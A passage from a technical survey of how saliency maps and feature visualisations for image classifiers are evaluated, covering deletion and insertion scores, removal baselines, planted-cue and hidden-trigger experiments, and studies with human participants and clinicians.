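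Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that gives one pixel 90% of the importance scores the same as a map that ranks the pixels in the same order but spreads the importance almost evenly. Deletion also can't rank redundant evidence. In the earlier saturation example, the output falls only once both pixels are gone, whichever is removed first.

### What a blank patch does to the network

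A convolutional network takes a value for every pixel, so an experiment that removes pixels has to replace them with something, such as black, grey or blurred versions of the originals. The resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. If the class probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the replacement itself, such as a black hole in the middle of a photograph.

Networks can confidently predict a class even when every pixel has been replaced, leaving a blank image. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found this in *Back to the Baseline* for most of the common replacement values.

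Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to deal with the disruption that removing pixels causes. ROAR removes from every image the pixels that a map ranks highest, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because this network was trained on images with blanks, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information about the class. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods tested with ROAR were hardly better than a random ranking of the pixels.

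That is a serious result, but because ROAR retrains the network, it measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that is available nowhere else in the image, rather than whether the original network used them. For example, a network might recognise shirts only by a coloured square in the corner, and a faithful map would mark that square. Once the square is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the shirt itself and be just as accurate. ROAR would then score the map as useless, although it correctly described the original network. The blanks can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. ROAR also needs a new round of training for each saliency method.

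Later work showed that a fixed replacement value can distort the results, which led to ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD fills the gaps by interpolating from the surrounding pixels. If two missing pixels in a row lie between pixels with the values 2 and 8, linear interpolation would fill in 4 and 6. This avoids leaving a sharp-edged hole, so the original network can classify the image without retraining. But interpolation also keeps some of the information it is supposed to remove. If a network recognises a lemon by its yellow colour, filling a hole in the lemon from the surrounding pixels makes the hole yellow again.

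### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast scan

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study of September 2026, measured how much the choice of replacement affects the result. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and repeated the deletion test with four kinds of removal. The first two replaced patches with black or white, using values far outside the range of the scans. The third was milder and used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, used no replacement, because a transformer can exclude a patch by stopping every other vector from taking information from it.

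| Removal | Random order | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. Someone who ran only this test could have concluded that the maps were worthless. The difference was clear with attention masking, which the researchers chose for their main comparison of the methods. Grad-CAM's score was almost the same with both kinds of masking, but the damage done by removing patches at random changed.

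The model has three classes, so equal confidence in each would be about 0.333. With black masking, even a random order brought the average confidence close to that level. The black patches evidently disrupted the model wherever they were, so the order mattered little. The researchers likewise attribute the similar scores to images that are too different from the training data.

According to the paper, rankings depend on the kind of removal, but the same two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, came out ahead all four times, with overlapping confidence intervals. They also led the insertion test with attention masking, scoring 0.637 and 0.621 against 0.505 for a random order. Yet their maps looked noticeably different for scans without a lesion, so similar scores don't mean that two methods give the same explanation.

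Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues met a related problem with brain scans. One version of their method combines several layers and produces finer maps than the version that uses only one. The finer maps had a worse deletion score (0.510 against 0.453) but a slightly better insertion score. They suggest that removing scattered pixels damages an image less than removing one connected region, and that deletion is least reliable on MRI, where local texture is diagnostic. They therefore gave more weight to insertion, on which their method did best.

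### A baseline made by feature visualisation

Picard and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of insertion. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet ResNet50, using 11 baselines to replace the removed pixels. These included single values, noise, local averages and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies. The ranking of methods by deletion changed considerably with the baseline, while the ranking by insertion stayed fairly stable.

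The reason for this stability turned out to be a poor one. At every step, the researchers measured the distance in the network's feature space between the altered image and the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Insertion begins with a completely artificial image, so the map that makes the image look normal soonest scores best. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the photograph was still largely intact. The researchers conclude that deletion could be reliable if the baseline removed information properly.

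The result of a deletion test depends on the baseline even for a linear model. Take the score $S = x_1 + 3x_2$ at the image $(1, 0.1)$. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 0.3, so the first pixel matters more. If random noise between 0 and 1 is added to a pixel, the second matters more, because the score changes by 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score with a zero baseline, whereas the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it with added noise. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the test favours methods that measure a pixel's contribution to the score or methods that measure the score's sensitivity to that pixel.

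They wanted a baseline that removes information while keeping the image reasonably close to the data, but no existing baseline did both. Filling the deleted region with a generative model doesn't solve the problem. In their example, a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. Deletion removes the snow first, but the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the information the network uses is still in the image.

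Their own baseline comes from feature visualisation. The program uses MACO, which fixes the strengths of the waves in an image and adjusts only their positions $\varphi$. But instead of maximising an activation, it looks for an image that produces none:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $f_\ell$ gives the activations that enter the last layer. If they are all zero, the class scores come only from that layer's fixed biases. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the view that no single colour is a neutral input for every classifier. The program can also make the image once for each network, without using the photograph under test, so the image cannot reintroduce snow that was removed from the photograph.

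This baseline gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the data. Part of that success follows from its construction, because Picard and colleagues measured the removal of information by the size of the class scores, which the optimisation reduces almost directly, and measured closeness to the data in the network's own features. The result also depends on how well the optimisation works. Geirhos and colleagues found that most of GoogLeNet's layers process optimised images quite differently from photographs. If that is also true of these baselines, an image can be neutral at the last layer and still produce unusual activations in earlier layers.

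### Maps trained to score well

The weaknesses of the deletion and insertion scores matter more when a program optimises maps for those scores. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps that score well on both for a given classifier. Both scores require sorting pixels by importance, which has no useful derivative, so they replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass from the scores back to the map. The trained network produces a detailed map in a single forward pass.

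During training they ranked regions instead of single pixels and kept varying the size of the regions, partly to prevent the network from exploiting pixel-level shortcuts, much as feature visualisation needs a regulariser to keep out noise. Their maps scored better than those of earlier methods and followed the outlines of objects more closely. But the network was trained to optimise those scores, so they are not independent evidence that the maps are faithful, and a map can follow an outline whether or not the classifier uses that outline.

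## Experiments with a planted cue

Experimenters can also build a classifier whose correct saliency map they know in advance. They add a feature to the training images, such as a watermark that appears only on one class, and train a network that depends on it. A faithful map for that network has to highlight that feature.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks tend to learn planted cues especially strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a fault in a real system. Success with a planted cue is therefore limited evidence that a method will find real faults.

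### Making sure that the network uses the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers concluded that a correct map should mark only the background.

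Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) objected to this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on these images also did well with the animal alone. The network could have used both the planted cue and the animal. If so, a map that marks part of the dog isn't wrong.

Researchers randomly assigned labels to photographs of two bird species, so that the bird gave no information about the label. They then added a cue to every photograph with the positive label. A network that ignored the cue would average 50% accuracy and have practically no chance of exceeding 95% on the 200 test images, so a network that exceeds 95% must be using the cue.

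For a region $F$ and a map with values $s_i$, they measured the share of the map inside the region:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

The share should be close to 1 for the region the cue can occupy, even in images without the cue, because a network can recognise the negative class by the missing watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of cue (blur, brightness, hue, noise and a watermark) and tested five methods on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently put nearly all the importance in the region with the cue. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the importance in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region gets a little over three times as much importance as one outside, but nearly a third of the importance is still misplaced.

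The maps were better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. Most of them did not improve as training went on and the networks relied more on the watermark. SHAP did better with more visible watermarks, so it was less useful for finding cues that are hard to see.

They also left the species partly predictive of the label. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the labels remains correct and the network is perfectly accurate. Adding the cue before the species raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it afterwards raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. The Shapley value averages the two gains, which gives the cue at least $1.5 - r$ of the total credit, or 90% for $r = 0.6$. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but it followed the expected decline only for watermarks.

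Other experiments differ in how certain the correct answer is. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, relied only on knowing that a feature matters more to one network than to another, and found that some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which makes the correct answer certain but is very different from real photographs and networks.

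### Why gradients also mark an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used images made of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label. The other always contained a square with lines through it. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the input gradient highlighted both the digit and the square.

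When the digit was always on top, the gradient marked only the digit. The square was the same in both experiments, so it can't have caused the difference. The change was that no image now had a digit in the bottom block. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where other images have their informative features.

An image with three pixels is enough to reproduce this effect. Suppose that either the first or the second pixel carries the signal, which is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and the remaining two pixels are zero. The score $S = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every such image correctly, and its gradient is always $(1, 1, 0)$. For the image $(1, 0, 0)$, the map therefore marks the empty second pixel as strongly as the first. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can behave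 the same way, with a gradient that is equally large at every position that ever carries the signal and zero elsewhere.

The gradient is correct here, since a 1 in the second pixel would raise the score and a digit in the other block might change the network's answer. But most people read a saliency map as showing where the evidence is in this image, and the map is misleading when read that way.

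In the three-pixel example, multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leak, because the second pixel is zero. The square in the experiment isn't blank, though, and Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the score) all marked it too. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient marked only the digit.

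Ordinary networks don't always show the effect. Yona and Greenfeld also randomised the positions of the pictures in their ImageNet pairs, but the maps marked only the relevant picture, perhaps because their network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

Shah and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in one copy of the dataset and only those with the smallest in another, then trained a new network on each. On two sets of photographs, ResNets predicted the label better from the pixels with the smallest gradients when fewer than about 40% of pixels remained. The result depends on retraining, which has drawbacks, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to artificial images.

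### Cues the user suspects and cues nobody suspects

With the birds and dogs, the 2020 study found that maps from 15 methods responded to the planted backgrounds. Thirteen had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with a mask of the whole background, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. The second comparison is generous because it partly compares each method with itself.

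Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

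Someone who already suspects the background can check whether the map marks it. It is harder to find a cue that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) separated these two cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of other images to the cue's class, and as sound if no cue did so for more than 10%.

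A user who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can look at saliency maps for images that contain it. The table gives the average similarity between those maps and a mask of the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
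| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps marked the tag, and Guided Backpropagation marked it best, despite its poor record in the randomisation tests. But the sound networks' maps marked the tag too. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it. A bright tag in the map is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on it. A better check would be to add the tag to other images and see whether the predicted label changes. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

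If nobody suspects the tag, the user may see only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the faulty and sound networks on such images. For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation, so the maps gave little sign of the fault, and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. However, a user with a single network has no second map to compare, and two sound networks might also produce rather different maps.

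A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, had similar results. Only some participants knew about the possible cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of the faulty network was 3 out of 5 whether or not participants knew about the cues, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The only group to reject the faulty network, with a median rating of 2, knew about the cues and used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues.

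### Twelve hidden triggers

Feature visualisation may have an advantage with unknown cues, because it needs no image that contains them. Casper and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with 12 hidden triggers, features that make the network return an unrelated label. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that produced "bullfrog". Four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as an elephant-skin texture that produced "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects in the photograph, such as a fork that produced "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

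Attribution methods can't find a trigger in images that don't contain it, so Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods on 100 images with a patch trigger. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask of the patch. They did the same for an edge detector and repeated the test on a VGG-19. Most methods did not clearly beat the edge detector, a baseline that had already raised doubts about some of them in 2018. Only occlusion beat it consistently, though the plain gradient and four methods that alter the input were modestly better than it on average.

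This score penalises maps that mark only part of the patch. The patch covered 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 8% of it. A map that marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of about 0.69, and one that marked only a tenth of the patch would have about 0.30. If the network uses only the smiley's eyes, a faithful map could therefore score badly and still show a person where the smiley is. Even so, scoring lower than an edge detector is a poor result.

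Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones, none of which received images with triggers. For each trigger, each method produced ten pictures for the label that the trigger makes the classifier output. The researchers then recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw the pictures from one method each, and the tenth saw all of them. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

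No single method averaged above 50%. Of the four that did best, two optimise an image generator to produce patches that change a photograph's label, and a third searches natural images for patches that affect the network in a similar way. The fourth is feature visualisation of the class score with an unusual parameterisation, in which a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position and the program adjusts that network's weights. Feature visualisation with the standard Fourier parameterisation showed no convincing success.

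Both versions of feature visualisation maximised the same score in the same network, so their results differed because of how they represented the image. Visualising ten hidden units that strongly affect the class worked less well than visualising the class score itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually involves several units and that pictures of single units add distractions.

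Nobody could reliably identify the style triggers with any method, which lowers the averages. If people using a method could only guess at the four styles, an overall average of 49% would mean they scored about 67% on the other eight triggers. The group that saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues write that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. The experiment doesn't support a direct ranking, because it scored the two families by different measures. It scored attribution on how well the maps matched the outline of a patch, and synthesis on how well the images helped a person pick the right answer from eight options. The study didn't test whether people could pick the right answer from the saliency maps, and a blurry map over a photograph with a smiley in it might have been enough. The study does show that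 some synthesis methods can give useful hints about a trigger without any example of it, although a real auditor wouldn't have the list of options either.

### One measure for both families

Denain and Steinhardt (2022) had already scored both families by the same measure in *Auditing Visualizations*. They took 12 sound ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed of their training, and 24 networks with some abnormality. For each image they compared the abnormal network's picture $z$ with the sound networks' pictures $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

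$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n} \sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

Here $d$ measures visual difference. Dividing by the average difference between sound networks avoids the problem in the 2022 comparison of X-ray maps, since maps that vary a lot even between sound networks no longer look suspicious. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every sound network.

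They tested four attribution methods and one form of feature visualisation, Caricatures, which generates an image that exaggerates what a layer detects in a given photograph. All five easily detected most networks whose accuracy had dropped, but did much worse on subtler faults. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| Method | Hidden trigger (6) | Class number printed in a corner (4) | Class missing from training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
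|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither family of methods was better in every case. Caricatures detected all six networks with a trigger, although none of the photographs contained one. Integrated Gradients detected only one of those six, but it detected every network that had learned the printed number. Some counts change with the measure of visual difference. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the networks with triggers, but other measures put this at one or five.

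The ranking changed when the task was to pick out the images that made a network behave abnormally. Given a random pair of images, one with a trigger and one without, the attribution methods scored the image with the trigger higher 94% to 100% of the time. Caricatures from most layers were much closer to the 50% expected by chance, though the deepest layer reached 69% to 93%. Saliency maps thus responded well to a trigger when the image contained one. Denain and Steinhardt interpreted the later result from 2023 in the same way, since most attribution methods roughly located the patch even though they failed to beat a simple baseline.

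Both tests were easy by design, so the failures are more informative than the successes. A method could also pass without showing what was wrong, because a score can be enough to tell that a network is unusual without helping anyone see that the cause is a number in the corner.

### The 2024 competition

The network with 12 triggers also had four secret ones, all everyday objects. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the attempts to find them. The competition also invited new methods to beat the earlier survey's best average of 49%. Jieun Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of one of the generator methods, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

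The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of five entries, two identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. One entry that identified three was a form of feature visualisation by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow that optimised the pixels directly with only weak regularisers. They had found that when they maximised the class score, the stronger natural features of the class tended to obscure the triggers, so they changed the objective. The natural features still often dominated, and Tagade and Rumbelow doubted that the method would be practical for finding triggers on a large scale.

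Only Yun's image generator and Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs found everything. TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures, ranking concepts by how much more sensitive the suspect network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. Yun's team also compared the suspect network's predictions with those of a sound one. The competition therefore shows that people can find hidden object triggers when they know which labels to investigate and have a sound network for comparison, but someone checking a new network for an unknown fault may have neither.

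## Experiments with human participants

In the survey on hidden triggers, participants had a task with a right answer, because each trigger was one of eight options. Many other studies only ask people how clear or trustworthy they find an explanation, which measures its plausibility. To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to test whether it helps people notice a classifier's mistakes or predict its behaviour.

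### Ratings of saliency maps

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues published a study in which 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, rated plain gradient maps. The students saw ten pictures of clothing and ten small colour photographs, each with maps from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one that combined adversarial training with a step that blurs the network's internal activations. They did not know which map came from which network.

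Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible of the three maps. The last two columns of the table describe the networks and maps for the colour photographs. Faithfulness here is a ROAD score, and higher is better.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
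|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 90.9% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 80.5% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.8% | 0.24 |

The students preferred the maps from robust networks, which have cleaner gradients. Their trust in the classification rose by a full point, even though these networks were ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. The robust networks were far more accurate under attack, at about 54% compared with 5%, but a saliency map does not show a network's accuracy. For the clothing pictures, faithfulness was almost the same for all three networks, at 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23.

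Students praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object, so they were judging plausibility. They could not know which pixels the networks had used, and the study had no task to test their understanding. *AttributionLab* points out that viewers can also be misled when the network did use the object but the map highlights something else, because they cannot tell that the map is wrong. The paper still considers human inspection useful for debugging.

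### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether saliency maps help people decide if a classifier's label is correct. They analysed answers from 161 people who saw ImageNet photographs and 159 who judged the breed of dogs in photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence in that label.

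Most groups also received one visual aid. One group got saliency maps from Grad-CAM, and another got them from extremal perturbation, which learns a mask of fixed size. A third got a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. A fourth saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network's features.

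| Visual aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar training images helped participants significantly more than Grad-CAM. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in usefulness, so a heatmap made without using the classifier was about as useful as one made to explain it. For dog breeds, participants did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar images than with no visual aid.

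These percentages depend partly on how readily people rejected a label, because the pool of test images contained twice as many wrong labels as right ones. Half of the wrong labels came from adversarial images. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on the original datasets by weighting the natural images by how often each kind occurs. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with the best heatmap 88.8%, so heatmaps did help with everyday objects. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people with heatmaps or only confidence scores did worse. People who saw similar training images reached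 82.9%.

The researchers suggest that most participants knew too little about dog breeds to improve on the network. A heatmap that covers much of a dog's body doesn't show which feature distinguishes one breed from another. On adversarial photographs of dogs, visual aids even tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

The ranking was the same among machine learning researchers. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, and six who saw similar training images averaged 76.7%. Neither experiment tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because the team had judged them too noisy to be useful after a pilot study.

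### Maps for wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. The studies compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to produce their own explanations. One, BagNet, adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and the other two compare parts of the image with parts of training images.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, they would have judged about 53% correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, participants also believed more than half of the wrong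 predictions.

A second task made it harder for participants to simply agree. They saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and chose the map for the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people had to rely on the maps. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For birds, participants with Grad-CAM maps chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the network was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong. The figures for ImageNet were 51.2% and 30.0%.

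The participants also guessed which of the four classes the network had predicted. When the network misclassified a bird, they identified the predicted class 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they identified the correct one. Grad-CAM maps therefore seem to convey some information about the network's prediction, which helps people identify the correct class only when that prediction is right.

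Participants' opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their results on the task. Across the studies, they rated their understanding of the method on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.7 before the task, 3.8 after it and 3.5 once they learned how well they had done. They also said they would give up the explanations only for a network that was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and by 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as autonomous driving.

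### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 crowd workers to predict a classifier's output, whether or not it was correct. Unlike finding the classifier's errors, this task does not require knowledge of the right answer. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Each participant did this three times.

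Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could reveal the classifier's answer. A method that marked "wolf" with a red square would let participants predict perfectly without explaining anything. One control group received maps of where people tend to look in a photograph, which contain no information about the classifier. This tested whether any heatmap would help, perhaps by making participants pay more attention.

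The experiment used three pairs of classes. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another network distinguished two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape. The third pair was kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a standard ResNet-50 often confused. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

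| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control (where people look) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

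Colin and colleagues define a method's utility as participants' accuracy with its maps divided by accuracy without maps. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, this is $82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34$. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad improved accuracy significantly on that task. On leaves, the methods that did so were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. No method helped with the foxes.

The husky result is good evidence that a map can help people learn a rule they would otherwise miss. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier rather than from just having a heatmap. But the rule was well suited to a saliency map, because someone who sees the background light up can guess that snow matters.

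Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on foxes because they show where the network looks but not what it detects there. *Feature Accentuation* illustrated the same limitation with an iguana. To test this explanation, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This fits the explanation, but three pairs of classes are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

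They also compared each method's utility with its deletion score. Methods with better scores were not more useful, and if anything slightly less so, which shows that a good deletion score is no substitute for testing the maps on people. The result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion is a questionable measure of it.

Scores for how well maps locate the object also correlated only weakly with people's accuracy in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, where the correlations for three such scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

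### Clinicians

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the map was not. The neurosurgeons completed the conditions one after another, so practice may have contributed to both improvements.

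Another study covered by the review surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps highly for understandability and trust, but the survey doesn't show that the maps improved their decisions. A randomised comparison with 118 people who were not medical experts found that counterfactual images were better than two attribution methods for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These images show how a scan would have to change to get a different label. The review rated all three studies as having a low risk of bias, a rating it gave to only eight studies (15.7%).

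A biased model is a harder test of explanations than an accurate one, because an accurate model makes few errors for an explanation to correct. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' judgements worse, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm. Showing an explanation beside each prediction is therefore not enough to protect against a biased model.

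### Optimised images compared with photographs

Feature visualisation needs a different test, because it explains what a unit responds to rather than why the network made a particular decision. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and one that hardly did, and asked them to pick the first kind. For reference, participants saw either images optimised with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet. Each set contained nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that did the opposite.

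Ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Optimised images therefore convey information, but less than photographs, which need no optimisation.

A second experiment with 23 participants gave similar results, 72% and 91%. Specialists did no better than other people. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose channels at random or picked ones known for clear visualisations. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret.

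Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of these explanations is to understand how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but the experiment does not test a possible strength of optimised images, which is that they might separate features that nearly always appear together in photographs. For example, a set of dog photographs cannot easily show whether a channel responds to the eyes or to the whole face.

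Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images isolate what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If optimised images isolate the cause of the activation, they should help people see which patch covers it.

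The study involved 323 crowd workers, and the analysis used 50 for each of five conditions. Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. It was 60% with no reference images. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore found no sign of the expected advantage for optimised images.

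The task used square patches of a fixed size, which may not cover exactly the feature that matters. Accuracy varied a lot between channels and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects. The two lead researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the result.

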